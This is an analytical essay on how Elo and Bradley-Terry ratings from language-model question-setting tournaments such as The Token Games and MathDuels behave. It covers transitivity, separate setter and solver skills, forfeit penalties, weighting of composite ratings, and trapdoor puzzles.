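# When ratings from model-versus-model question games are transitive and meaningful

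## What a rating from question-setting games is

A question-setting game is a test in which language models write questions for one another and try to answer the ones they receive. The organisers use the results to give each model a numerical rating, usually on the Elo scale used in chess. Mathematicians played similar games centuries ago. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within forty or fifty days would win. Fior was relying on a secret method for solving one type of cubic equation, which his dying teacher, del Ferro, had taught him. According to *Niccolò Tartaglia*, a biography in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics archive, Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in under two hours, while Fior made little headway with Tartaglia's.

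### Why models test one another

People usually compare language models using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are also near the highest score yet reached. They looked at the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had already saturated. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is thin. Benchmarks with more questions saturated less, as did expert-written ones when compared with others of similar age.

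Experts are writing more and harder questions to test models, at rising cost. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that one such set, Humanity's Last Exam, was created because models had passed 90% on popular tests. Its makers offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) compare that figure with the roughly $2,400 they spent on a whole tournament in which 18 models wrote the puzzles.

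The real limit on human-written benchmarks may be human ability rather than money. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant to be within reach of only the top human experts. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stage this leads to, in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough to separate the best models, can't check the proposed answers, and can't tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

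Having models examine each other is one of several solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends tests that use images, run longer, have no tidy answer, or start from problems no human has solved. The particular advantage of question-setting games is a scale with no fixed top. Comparing candidates doesn't require knowing in advance how good the best one is. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question everyone answers, or nobody does, gives no information about who is better. An examiner weaker than the candidates will tend to produce questions that everyone answers, but a stronger model that joins the game can, in principle, set harder ones.

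### From one round to a table of results

A round begins when one model, the setter, writes a question and commits to an answer. A validity check follows, because otherwise the surest way to stump an opponent would be to ask a question that has no answer. Henniger and Poesia run the setter's own solution through the puzzle's code. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sends a problem to a separate verifier model whenever any solver gets it wrong. Marro and colleagues let the solver challenge the question and the setter's answer. A panel of models then votes on the objection, and humans decide when the panel splits.

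The solver sees only the question, and its attempt counts if the question is valid. If the solver fails, the setter wins the round. If the solver succeeds, Henniger and Poesia's *The Token Games* records a draw, while Marro and colleagues give the solver the win. If the setter's own answer is wrong, *The Token Games* gives the opponent the point, while Marro and colleagues discard the question.

These choices change what information the rating is based on. Suppose models X and Y set each other seven valid questions. X answers all seven of Y's, and Y answers six of X's. Under the rules of *The Token Games*, X wins the match 1–0, and the rating counts this as a single win, just as it would a 7–0 match. Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, the same fourteen attempts count as thirteen wins for solvers and one for a setter, each tied to a particular question.

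The results of many such rounds form a table. The rows and columns can both be models, with each cell holding the results of one pairing from the pool (the set of models that play one another). Alternatively, the rows can be solvers and the columns questions, with each cell recording whether the solver answered correctly. The formulas for the two kinds of table are nearly the same.

### Elo, Bradley-Terry and Rasch

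An Elo rating R is a number per player, chosen so that differences predict results:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. If draws are possible, this probability is better read as an expected score, with 1 for a win and half a point for a draw.

Chess ratings change after every game: new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score), where K sets the size of the step. The result depends on the order of play, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a different fitting method. For example, if two models start at 1000 with K at 32 and each beats the other once, they finish about three points apart, with the winner of the last game ahead. Giving the latest game some extra influence is reasonable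 for a human player, whose form changes, but it only adds noise for a model whose weights are frozen.

Most organisers therefore fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo. Each player i has a strength s_i, and the log-odds that i beats j (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal s_i − s_j. In terms of probability:

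P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Write w_ij for the number of times i beat j. The fit picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood, a sum over all pairs:

Σ [ w_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + w_ji log σ(s_j − s_i) ]

A draw usually counts as half a win for each side. If two models play six games and one of them has three wins, two draws and a loss, this counts as four wins to two. If they were the only models in the pool, the odds would be 2 to 1 and the gap in strength would be ln 2, or about 0.69. This convention loses some information, since six draws look the same as three wins each. If a model wins every game, the likelihood keeps rising as its strength goes to infinity, so no best value exists. Marro and colleagues deal with this by adding a mild statistical pull towards zero.

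On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Bradley-Terry ratings use natural logarithms, so one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A 100-point Elo lead is therefore about 0.576 units, which gives odds of e^0.576, or 1.78 to 1, and an expected score of 1.78/2.78, or 64%.

The Rasch model comes from educational testing and covers the table of solvers against questions. Each solver m has an ability a_m and each question p a difficulty d_p:

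P(m answers p correctly) = σ(a_m − d_p)

As Xu and colleagues note, this is Bradley-Terry with a question in place of one of the players. A hard question "beats" most solvers. Solvers never play each other, so the fit compares them only through the questions they attempted. It also estimates each question's difficulty, from which an organiser can work out a rating for the model that set it.

### Why a rating needs an anchor

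Every formula above contains only differences. Adding 500 points to every model in the pool changes no prediction, so the results can't determine where zero is. Researchers have to choose it, and their choices vary. Henniger and Poesia fix whichever model comes first in the alphabet at 1000. Xu and colleagues fix one model, Grok-4.1-fast-high, at 1500. Marro and colleagues make the solvers' strengths sum to zero before converting them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates models that play board games and similar games, sets the weakest model at 0.

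It follows that a rating means nothing away from its pool. GPT-5.4 has 1746 in *The Token Games* and Gemini 4 Carbon has about 1648 at chess in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, and it would be a mistake to conclude anything from the 98 points between them. One figure is a lead of 746 over Claude Haiku 4.5 at puzzles, the other a lead of 1648 over the worst chess player in a field of 39. (Keeping an anchor steady while models come and go is a further problem.)

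Even the differences between ratings may be unreliable. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight language models judge pairs of chatbot answers, fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the verdicts, and compared these with ratings from human votes. The rankings agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but the distances between ratings were off by an average of 27 to 63 points, depending on the judge. The ratings were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, so they overstated how often the favourite would win.

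### Transitive, additive, and about one thing

Results are transitive if A tends to beat C whenever A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. If three models beat one another in a circle, each 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every game, when the favored side's chance is actually 60%.

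Transitivity is enough to rank models, but Bradley-Terry also requires the results to be additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The invented pool below is transitive but not additive.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction after equal numbers of games |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 71% |
| B over C | 55% | 46% |
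| A over C | 60% | 69% |

The true order is A, B, C, since A beats both others and B beats C. If the results were additive, A would beat C 83% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. (The sum of the log-odds around the loop is called curl, and it is zero when the results are additive.) The fit spreads the discrepancy across the three pairings and rates C about 24 points above B, even though B usually beats C. This happens because B loses heavily to A. With equal numbers of games, Bradley-Terry ranks players by total score, and B's total is lower than C's.

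Ratings also depend on the schedule. If A plays both B and C, who never meet each other, C finishes 170 points ahead of B. If B plays both A and C, who never meet each other, B finishes 35 points ahead of C, even though nobody's ability has changed. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever the underlying win rates are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final Elo ratings. They also prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the players has a unique set of final ratings, however badly the model's assumptions fail, so a stable set of ratings is no evidence that the ratings fit.

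Now an additive pool, also invented:

| Pairing | Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| E over F | 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| D over F | 69% | 2.25 | 0.81 | 141 |

These results meet Elo's standards. The odds multiply and the log-odds add, apart from rounding, so one number per model reproduces every win rate. In the long run, the ratings don't depend on the schedule.

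But suppose half the questions in these games were about ciphers and half about algebra, and somebody splits the results:

| Pairing | All questions | Ciphers | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| E over F | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| D over F | 69% | 96% | 42% |

F, with the lowest rating, is the best of the three at algebra. The rating combines ability in algebra and ciphers, on which the players rank in opposite orders, and D leads because its advantage in ciphers is larger than its disadvantage in algebra. A different mix of questions would reverse the order. The combined results don't show this, so it can only be seen by looking at the questions. In a question-setting game the players write the questions, so the organisers don't control the mix. In *The Token Games*, about half of the puzzles GPT-5.5 set had the tag "cryptography", while GPT-5.4 stood out for hashing,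 which was a tag on 48.3% of its puzzles.

If a rating measures one capability, models should keep the same order when the type of question changes, and a model should move up only because it is better at the capability the rating is meant to measure. Additivity guarantees neither condition. Marro and colleagues caution, about their own ratings for question-setters, that a model that writes harder questions is not necessarily better in any general sense.

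Fior's problems show how an order could be consistent without meaning much. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of quotations from the dispute, includes some of them. One asks for the profit on a sapphire and another for the height at which a tree broke, but by Tartaglia's account all thirty came down to the same type of cubic equation. Tartaglia had found the general rule only eight days before the sealed sets were due for collection. Without it, he or anyone else in Venice would presumably have solved few or none. Fior could have stumped everyone who lacked the rule with the same thirty problems, and his rating as a question-setter would have been high and very stable, but it would have measured whether del Ferro had told him the secret rule. Tartaglia made each of his own thirty problems a different kind to show, he said, that his grounding didn't rest on one or two private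 discoveries.

For any rating from these games, we should ask whether one number per model predicts which model beats which and, if it does, what that number measures.

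## Setting questions and answering them as two separate skills

In a question-setting game, every model both sets and answers questions, and a single rating covers both skills. A few lines of algebra show that the ratings can put the models in a consistent order even if the two skills don't draw on one underlying ability.

### Two unrelated skills, one consistent order

Give each model two numbers, a setting skill a and a solving skill s, and assume nothing about any link between them. Suppose the log-odds that solver B fails a question from setter A equal a_A − s_B. (This is the Rasch model seen from the question's side, with all of one setter's questions equally hard.) Then:

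P(B fails A's question) = σ(a_A − s_B)

P(A fails B's question) = σ(a_B − s_A)

Let A and B set each other the same number of valid questions, with a point to the setter for each failure. For every pair of questions, A's expected lead is

σ(a_A − s_B) − σ(a_B − s_A)

The function σ always rises when the number inside it rises, so this lead is positive exactly when a_A − s_B is greater than a_B − s_A. Moving the terms around gives

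a_A + s_A > a_B + s_B

So A has the better expected score exactly when A's two skills add up to more than B's. Because these sums are numbers, their order can't form a cycle, and the results are perfectly transitive. Giving solvers a point for each right answer, as Marro and colleagues do, doubles every expected lead but doesn't change the order.

Three invented models show how little the order reveals:

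| Model | Setting skill | Solving skill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| H | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

H fails 57% of G's questions and G fails 50% of H's, so G beats H. J fails 40% of H's questions and H fails 33% of J's, so H beats J. J fails 75% of G's questions and G fails 62% of J's, so G also beats J. All three results fit the order G, H, J, even though G is the worst solver and H is the worst setter.

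These results can even be additive, which is the stricter condition that Bradley-Terry needs. Take a duel with one question each and ignore the draws. Write p for the chance that A's question stumps B and q for the chance that B's stumps A. The odds that A wins the duel, as against losing it, are p(1 − q) to q(1 − p), and the logarithm of those odds works out to exactly (a_A + s_A) − (a_B + s_B). For G over H it is 0.3, for H over J it is 0.3, and for G over J it is 0.6. The curl is zero and Bradley-Terry fits without error, although the "strength" it recovers is the sum of two unrelated things. (In longer duels the additivity is only approximate, but the order stays the same.)

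A table of wins and losses therefore can't show that a game measures a single capability, even when the ratings fit the results closely. Testing this requires splitting the results by role. The derivation also assumes that every question is valid and that no setter's questions are unusually hard for a particular solver. Both assumptions fail to some extent in real tournaments.

### The Token Games by role

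The puzzles in *The Token Games* are short Python functions that return true or false, and a model solves one by finding any input that makes it return true. In one round, DeepSeek V3.2 set a puzzle with a twelve-digit answer in mind, but GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked. In another, DeepSeek asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 on division by 1,022,117, and gave 123,456 as its own answer. That was wrong, so DeepSeek lost the point to Claude Haiku 4.5 by forfeit, meaning that Haiku did not have to try the puzzle.

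The two models take turns setting puzzles over a 14-round duel, so each sets seven. Both can see the earlier puzzles and their outcomes, but not each other's private reasoning. A model scores a point only when its opponent is stumped or forfeits, and the Elo ratings depend only on who won each duel.

Henniger and Poesia entered 18 models, counting GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 twice because each also played at low reasoning effort. Each pair of models played six duels, with each model setting first in three. There were 918 duels in total, and each model set 714 puzzles. An earlier edition, from February 2026, had ten models and 90 duels of ten rounds.

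The table below gives the results by role. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the points a model scored in all its duels minus the points it conceded.

| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Own puzzles that stumped the opponent | Own puzzles forfeited | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 431 | 44 | +641 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 273 | 69 | +412 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 205 | 26 | +371 |
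| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 241 | 75 | +314 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 121 | 35 | +262 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 95 | 17 | +211 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 91.5% | 88 | 55 | +184 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5% | 133 | 174 | +137 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.8% | 96 | 88 | +120 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (low effort) | 85.5% | 88 | 125 | +92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 13 | 23 | +2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.8% | 58 | 241 | −91 |
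| Grok 4 Fast | 62.0% | 43 | 206 | −201 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 83 | 370 | −225 |
| GPT-5.5 (low effort) | 89.3% | 68 | 474 | −240 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.9% | 49 | 387 | −285 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 53.4% | 4 | 678 | −790 |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 1 | 534 | −914 |

Good solvers are mostly good setters too. The rank correlation between the two roles is 0.81, close to the 0.85 of the February edition. But the correlation depends heavily on which models are in the pool. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 take the top two places in both roles, and Qwen3 Coder and GPT-4o take the bottom two. Without those four, the correlation among the other fourteen drops to 0.59. Almost any two skills will look related in a pool that ranges from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but people usually use ratings to choose between models much closer in ability.

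### Why the overall rating is nearly a setter rating

Henniger and Poesia also fit separate Elo ratings for setting and solving. The setter ranking and the overall ranking have a Kendall correlation of 0.98. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so the two rankings differ on only one or two of them.

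The scoring rule explains this. A gets a point when its puzzle stumps B or when B forfeits, and B's points come the same way, so

A's points − B's points = (A's stumps − A's forfeits) − (B's stumps − B's forfeits)

A duel thus compares two setting records. The formula doesn't count correct solutions, so a strong solver gains only by limiting the opponent's stumps. When most models solve most of the valid puzzles they see, strong solvers have little room to stand out. Each model's net points are the sum of a setting part (its stumps minus its forfeits) and a solving part (opponents' forfeits minus its own failures). Excluding Qwen3 Coder and GPT-4o, the setting part ranges from −406 to +387, while the solving part ranges only from −38 to +254.

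Solving well does seem to help a model indirectly, by leading its opponents to forfeit more puzzles. Opponents forfeited 259 puzzles against GPT-5.4 and only 103 against GPT-4o. If each setter had forfeited at the same rate against every opponent, the figures would have been about 210 and 182. Presumably setters whose puzzles keep getting solved try harder ones and get their own answers wrong, a risk they don't need to take to beat GPT-4o.

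### Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 at low effort

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks 15th of 18 at solving puzzles and 16th by the number of its puzzles that stumped an opponent, but 11th by Elo rating. GPT-5.5 at low effort ranks 5th and 12th on those two measures, but 14th by Elo rating. A rating that combined only those two measures could hardly place Haiku above GPT-5.5.

Haiku finished with a better points balance than GPT-5.5 at low effort because it forfeited far less often. A model forfeits when it gets the answer to its own puzzle wrong, which Haiku did on 23 of 714 puzzles and GPT-5.5 on 474. Haiku scored 189 points in the tournament, 176 from opponents' forfeits and 13 from stumping an opponent. It conceded 187, mostly by failing to solve opponents' puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 287 points and conceded 527, 474 through forfeits and 53 by failing to solve opponents' puzzles.

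With forfeits excluded, GPT-5.5 at low effort and Haiku change places. On valid puzzles, GPT-5.5 at low effort stumped its opponents 28% of the time and failed 11% of their puzzles, while Haiku stumped its opponents 2% of the time and failed 30%. By this measure, GPT-5.5 at low effort is the fifth-hardest setter in the pool and the fifth-best solver. Only a third of its puzzles were valid, and those might not be typical of what it was attempting, but the difference from Haiku is far too large for this selection to be a likely explanation.

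Forfeits need some penalty to deter impossible puzzles. A model that commits to a wrong answer two times in three also has a real defect, though GPT-5.5 mostly overcomes it with more reasoning, forfeiting 69 puzzles instead of 474. But the penalty under these rules is as large as the reward for a stump, so a setter does better with a trivial puzzle than with one whose answer is uncertain. If GPT-5.5 at low effort had set only trivial puzzles and faced the same puzzles from its opponents, it would have finished on +166 points instead of −240. Some of the rating gap between it and Haiku therefore reflects a tendency to play safe, which is neither setting skill nor solving skill in the ordinary sense.

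In a more extreme case from the February edition, GPT-5.2 at its default setting forfeited 88 of its 90 puzzles and came last of ten, although it solved 53% of the valid puzzles it received.

### How far the results repeat

Henniger and Poesia played each ordered pairing three times, so they can measure how much of the ranking is due to luck. In 61% of the 306 pairings, all three duels ended the same way. In 17.6%, the same model won one duel and lost another, and the remaining pairings had a mix of draws and wins by one model. If the repetitions are treated as three separate tournaments, their rankings correlate at 0.95. A standard formula for combining repeated tests then puts the reliability of the full tournament at 0.98. Henniger and Poesia computed confidence intervals by refitting the ratings to 1,000 random resamples of the duels. The top two models keep their order in 97% of the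 resamples, and most of the uncertainty is in the middle of the table.

These numbers are good, but models at the extremes of the pool inflate them. GPT-4o's pairings ended the same way 97% of the time and Qwen3 Coder's 91%, mainly because both models nearly always lost. For GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20, in the middle of the pool, about a third of pairings included both a win and a loss. Repeatability also doesn't solve the forfeit problem, since a fourth tournament under the same rules would most likely rank Haiku above GPT-5.5 at low effort again.

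Another check concerns the second assumption in the derivation, that a model's setting skill is the same against every opponent. After the tournament, three models (Qwen3.8 27B, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4 Fast, which had also been a player) attempted all the valid puzzles. Henniger and Poesia ranked the setters by how often these three models failed to solve their puzzles, and again by how often opponents had failed in the duels. The ranking based on the three models' average correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the duels. They conclude that the duels measure how hard the puzzles are rather than the quirks of particular opponents.

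That holds for the average difficulty of a setter's puzzles, but the data also show clear interactions between setters and solvers. If log-odds depended only on the difference between setting skill and solving skill, the ratio of Qwen3.8's odds of success to Grok 4 Fast's would be the same for every setter. Qwen's odds were 2.3 times Grok's on GPT-5.5's puzzles. They were 27 times Grok's on GPT-5.4's puzzles, which lean towards hashing, because Grok solved only 13 out of 670. Grok did slightly better than Qwen on Grok's own puzzles. The additive formula is therefore only a fair first approximation here.

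### MathDuels by role

MathDuels, the mathematics tournament run by Xu and colleagues, separates the roles of setter and solver. Its 19 entrants, which include some models entered at two levels of reasoning effort, each wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, including analysis and probability. The setter drafts a problem and then makes it harder. A verifier model excluded 11 of the 570 problems as badly posed, leaving 559.

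A model's solver rating is its ability in a Rasch fit, and its author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. Its overall rating is a composite, the plain average of the two. GPT-5.4 leads as a solver, with 2268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214. Gemini leads as an author by a wider margin, 1624 to 1473, and so comes first overall with 1919 to GPT-5.4's 1870. (Both ran at high effort.)

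Solving and authoring are less closely related here than in *The Token Games*. The rank correlation between the solver and author columns is 0.59 across the whole pool, including the extremes. Grok 4.20 ranks 7th as a solver but last as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranks last as a solver but 8th as an author.

Xu and colleagues give examples of how models differ in the questions they set. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups of order 2024 satisfy a condition on their elements of odd order. A solver has to work out how the condition restricts the group's structure before it can start counting, and 8 of the 19 models got it right. Grok 4.20 asked for the degree of a number field that a standard formula gives directly, and all 19 got it right. More advanced subject matter doesn't always make a problem harder. GPT-5.2 wrote one problem in algebraic topology that 17 models solved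 and another about colouring the corners of a twelve-sided polygon that only 11 solved.

A wrong answer key has different consequences for the problem's author in MathDuels and The Token Games. In MathDuels, Kimi K2.5 asked for the number of subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 12 in which no two members differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the right answer is 98, which 16 of the 19 models found. The verifier corrected the key and kept the problem. In The Token Games, a mistake like that loses the round. An author rating in MathDuels is therefore closer to a measure of difficulty alone than a setter rating in The Token Games, which also depends on accuracy.

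Reducing a model's reasoning effort usually affects setting and solving by different amounts. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4 loses 310 points as a solver and 158 as an author when it goes from high to low effort. Gemini 3 Flash loses 680 and 175, and GPT-5.4 mini loses 354 and 127. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, losing a little over 400 in each role. In The Token Games, lower effort mostly hurts setting. GPT-5.5 at low effort still solves 89% of valid puzzles, down from 98%, but its forfeits increase sevenfold. Whether less reasoning hurts setting or solving more seems to depend on which player is penalized for a wrong answer key.

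A smaller study, *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that the two skills are separate. Eight models set questions in mathematics and programming, answered one another's, and marked the answers. In programming, the study measured solving by a model's average mark on the others' questions, and setting by how poorly the other models scored on its questions. OpenAI's o3-mini solved well but set some of the easiest questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong at both. The paper calls the two abilities "decoupled".

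Each model set only one question in each of five runs, so the evidence that o3-mini is a weak setter is limited to five programming questions. The setting and solving scores also affect each other, because no model answers its own questions. Setting hard questions therefore slightly raises a model's average as a solver, and setting easy ones lowers it. The league ranked models only on their answers, so setting a hard question earned no points. The study therefore adds evidence that the gap between setting and answering also appears in games that don't reward stumping an opponent.

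### What equal weights do

MathDuels weights solving and authoring equally in its composite rating, but solving has more influence on the final order because solver ratings vary more. Solver ratings run from 1264 to 2268, a spread of 1,004 points, while author ratings run from 1020 to 1624, a spread of 604. The standard deviations are about 241 for solving and 158 for authoring, so a composite would need to weight solving at roughly 40% and authoring at 60% to give them equal influence.

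Recalculating the composite shows which places depend on the choice:

| Weight on solving | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1624 | 1473 | 1427 | 1307 | 1401 |
| 40% | 1860 | 1791 | 1675 | 1601 | 1618 |
| 50% (published) | 1919 | 1870 | 1737 | 1675 | 1673 |
| 75% | 2067 | 2069 | 1892 | 1859 | 1808 |
| 100% | 2214 | 2268 | 2047 | 2043 | 1944 |

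Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first until solving gets about 74% of the weight, when GPT-5.4 overtakes it. GPT-5.2 is third at any weighting because it is third in both setting and solving. Claude Opus 4.6 is fourth by two points at equal weights, but it falls behind Gemini 3 Flash when solving gets less than about 49% of the weight. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort is eighth-best at setting questions, but it ranks last overall when solving gets more than about 35% of the weight.

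Equal weights can still be justified from the derivation. The Rasch fit subtracts difficulty from ability, which puts both on a single scale. If the additive model holds, the model with the higher sum of its two ratings would win a head-to-head duel, and the plain average is half that sum. Equal weights on the raw points therefore suit a composite meant to predict duels, while the 40–60 split suits one meant to credit the two skills equally. The prediction would be rough, because the formula treats all of one author's problems as equally difficult when they vary a good deal. Xu and colleagues could defend either choice, but the two composites measure different things and rank different models fourth.

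The margins also need intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's composite has a 95% interval of 1856 to 2000 and GPT-5.4's is 1798 to 1975, so the 49-point gap between them isn't enough to establish which is first. On average, a model's plausible ranks span about five of the 19 places. The intervals in Xu and colleagues' table are for the composite, so readers can't tell which role the uncertainty comes from. The author rating is probably less certain than the solver rating, because it averages at most 30 problems while a solver's rating draws on more than 500. A problem that every model solves also has no finite difficulty in a plain Rasch fit, for the same reason that a model that wins every game has no finite Bradley-Terry strength. The rating of a model that writes many easy problems therefore depends partly on how the fitting method handles them.

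A sound report of one of these tournaments would publish a setter rating and a solver rating for every model, each with an interval. It would count forfeits separately, so that readers could tell models that set easy questions from models that set wrong ones. If it also offered a composite rating, it would state the weights, the spread of each component, and what the composite is supposed to predict. Comparing two models requires an interval on the difference between their ratings. In *The Token Games*, for instance, the intervals are all relative to Claude Haiku 4.5, whose own interval has zero width only because it is the anchor.

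## Questions that are hard for reasons other than ability

The overall rating in *The Token Games* is nearly a rating of how well models set questions, so its meaning depends on why solvers fail. Sometimes they fail because the setter has an ability they lack. But a setter can also stump a much stronger model with a question that takes no particular ability to write.

### Four ways to stump a stronger model

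The crudest way to make a question hard without testing ability is to give it no answer. Grok 4.20 produced such a question, apparently by accident, that required a value equal to zero whose reciprocal is negative. The intended answer was negative zero, which works under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, but Python raises an error when dividing by any zero, so no value satisfies the puzzle. A question with several correct answers is just as effective if the marking accepts only the one the setter chose.

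A setter can also submit a wrong answer to its own question, as Kimi K2.5 did with its counting problem in MathDuels. Without a check on that answer, every model that found the right one would have been marked wrong.

A question can also be hard because its answer is private information. "What number am I thinking of?" has a definite answer, but only the setter knows it. If the number is between one and a million, every answerer has a one in a million chance of guessing it, however well they reason.

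A trapdoor is a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, the setter multiplies two 20-digit primes and asks for the factors of the product. Long multiplication takes about 400 single-digit multiplications. A solver that tries one divisor after another might need up to 10^20 steps to find the factors, and Pollard's rho, a much better standard method, still needs about 10^10. Adding a digit to each prime increases the setter's work by about 10% and roughly triples the work for a solver using Pollard's rho. The question is valid, the setter's answer is correct, and the solver has all the information it needs in principle.

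Checking answers by program rules out puzzles that have no solution and puzzles whose setter has the wrong answer. Each puzzle in *The Token Games* has a function f. If f(s) is true for the setter's solution s, the puzzle has at least one solution and the setter's answer is correct by definition. Any other input that makes f true also counts, so solvers aren't penalized for finding a different solution. Grok's puzzle failed this check, so Grok lost the point.

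A plain guess-my-number puzzle fails too, because the setter has to write the number into the code and the solver can read the code. The setter can avoid this by using a hash, a value that is easy to compute from a number but practically impossible to reverse. The puzzle then asks for a number with a given hash, and the setter's private number serves as a trapdoor.

The check can't rule out trapdoor questions. In the factoring puzzle, f(x) is true if x divides N exactly and 1 < x < N. The setter made N by multiplying primes, so it can submit one of them and the program will accept it. This proves that the answer is correct, but not that anyone could find it without having built the question.

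### Ciphers and hashes in The Token Games

*The Token Games* effectively encourages trapdoors. It tells the setter to write a puzzle whose solutions are as hard as possible to find and warns of a penalty if the sample solution is wrong, but it doesn't require the setter to be able to find the solution from the puzzle alone.

The two strongest setters, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, tend to write puzzles about hashing and cryptography, which are hard topics. Henniger and Poesia had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, label the puzzles by topic, and compared the labels with the results of the three models that attempted every valid puzzle after the tournament. Those models solved 72% of all puzzles and 94% of those about manipulating digits, but only 45% of those tagged "cryptography" and 36% of those tagged "hmac", a type of keyed hash. In one round, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code. The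 intended factor was 2^127 − 1, a well-known 39-digit prime, and Grok 4.20 didn't find it.

Writing a trapdoor question still takes some skill here, because setters seem to do their arithmetic without running code. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the theory behind a famous equation of Fermat's but multiplied wrongly and lost the point. GPT-5.5 built a sound elliptic-curve puzzle but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant. Setters can avoid the arithmetic by using published values, but opponents may know them too. GPT-5.5 once disguised the header of the first Bitcoin block as a search through four billion numbers, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered from memory.

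To check for puzzles that depend on a secret, Henniger and Poesia gave each setter its own valid puzzles again after the tournament, without its notes. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often a setter solved the puzzles that had stumped its opponents.

| Setter | Own valid puzzles re-solved | Puzzles that stumped the opponent | Of these, re-solved by the setter |
|---|---|---|---|
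| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 431 | 332 (77%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 273 | 254 (93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4% | 241 | 195 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6% | 205 | 131 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.0% | 133 | 78 (59%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.5% | 121 | 93 (77%) |
| All 18 models | 90.0% | 2,090 | 1,611 (77%) |

If GPT-5.5 picks two primes at random and sets the factoring of their product as a puzzle, a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 has no advantage over an opponent, because neither knows the primes. When the fresh copy solves a puzzle, that puzzle didn't depend on a secret of this kind. GPT-5.5 re-solved 93% of its stumpers, so most of its cryptography puzzles were about cryptography but didn't depend on such a secret.

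GPT-5.4 failed only 5 of the 455 valid puzzles its opponents set, but 115 of its own 670. It probably wrote many of the ones it failed by starting from the answer and working backwards. Human puzzle-writers do this too, but it means that some of GPT-5.4's points come from having the answer first. It would still lead if setters got credit only for stumpers they could re-solve. The top four setters would stay in the same order, and Claude Opus 4.7 would overtake GPT-5.4 mini for fifth.

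Both the opponent and the setter failed to solve about 5% of valid puzzles, and GPT-5.4 wrote about a fifth of those. Henniger and Poesia take the fact that the strongest setters wrote most of them as a sign of genuine difficulty. But trapdoors would produce the same pattern, since strong setters are the ones that can do the arithmetic. The setter also had only one more try at each puzzle, so a failure could be bad luck.

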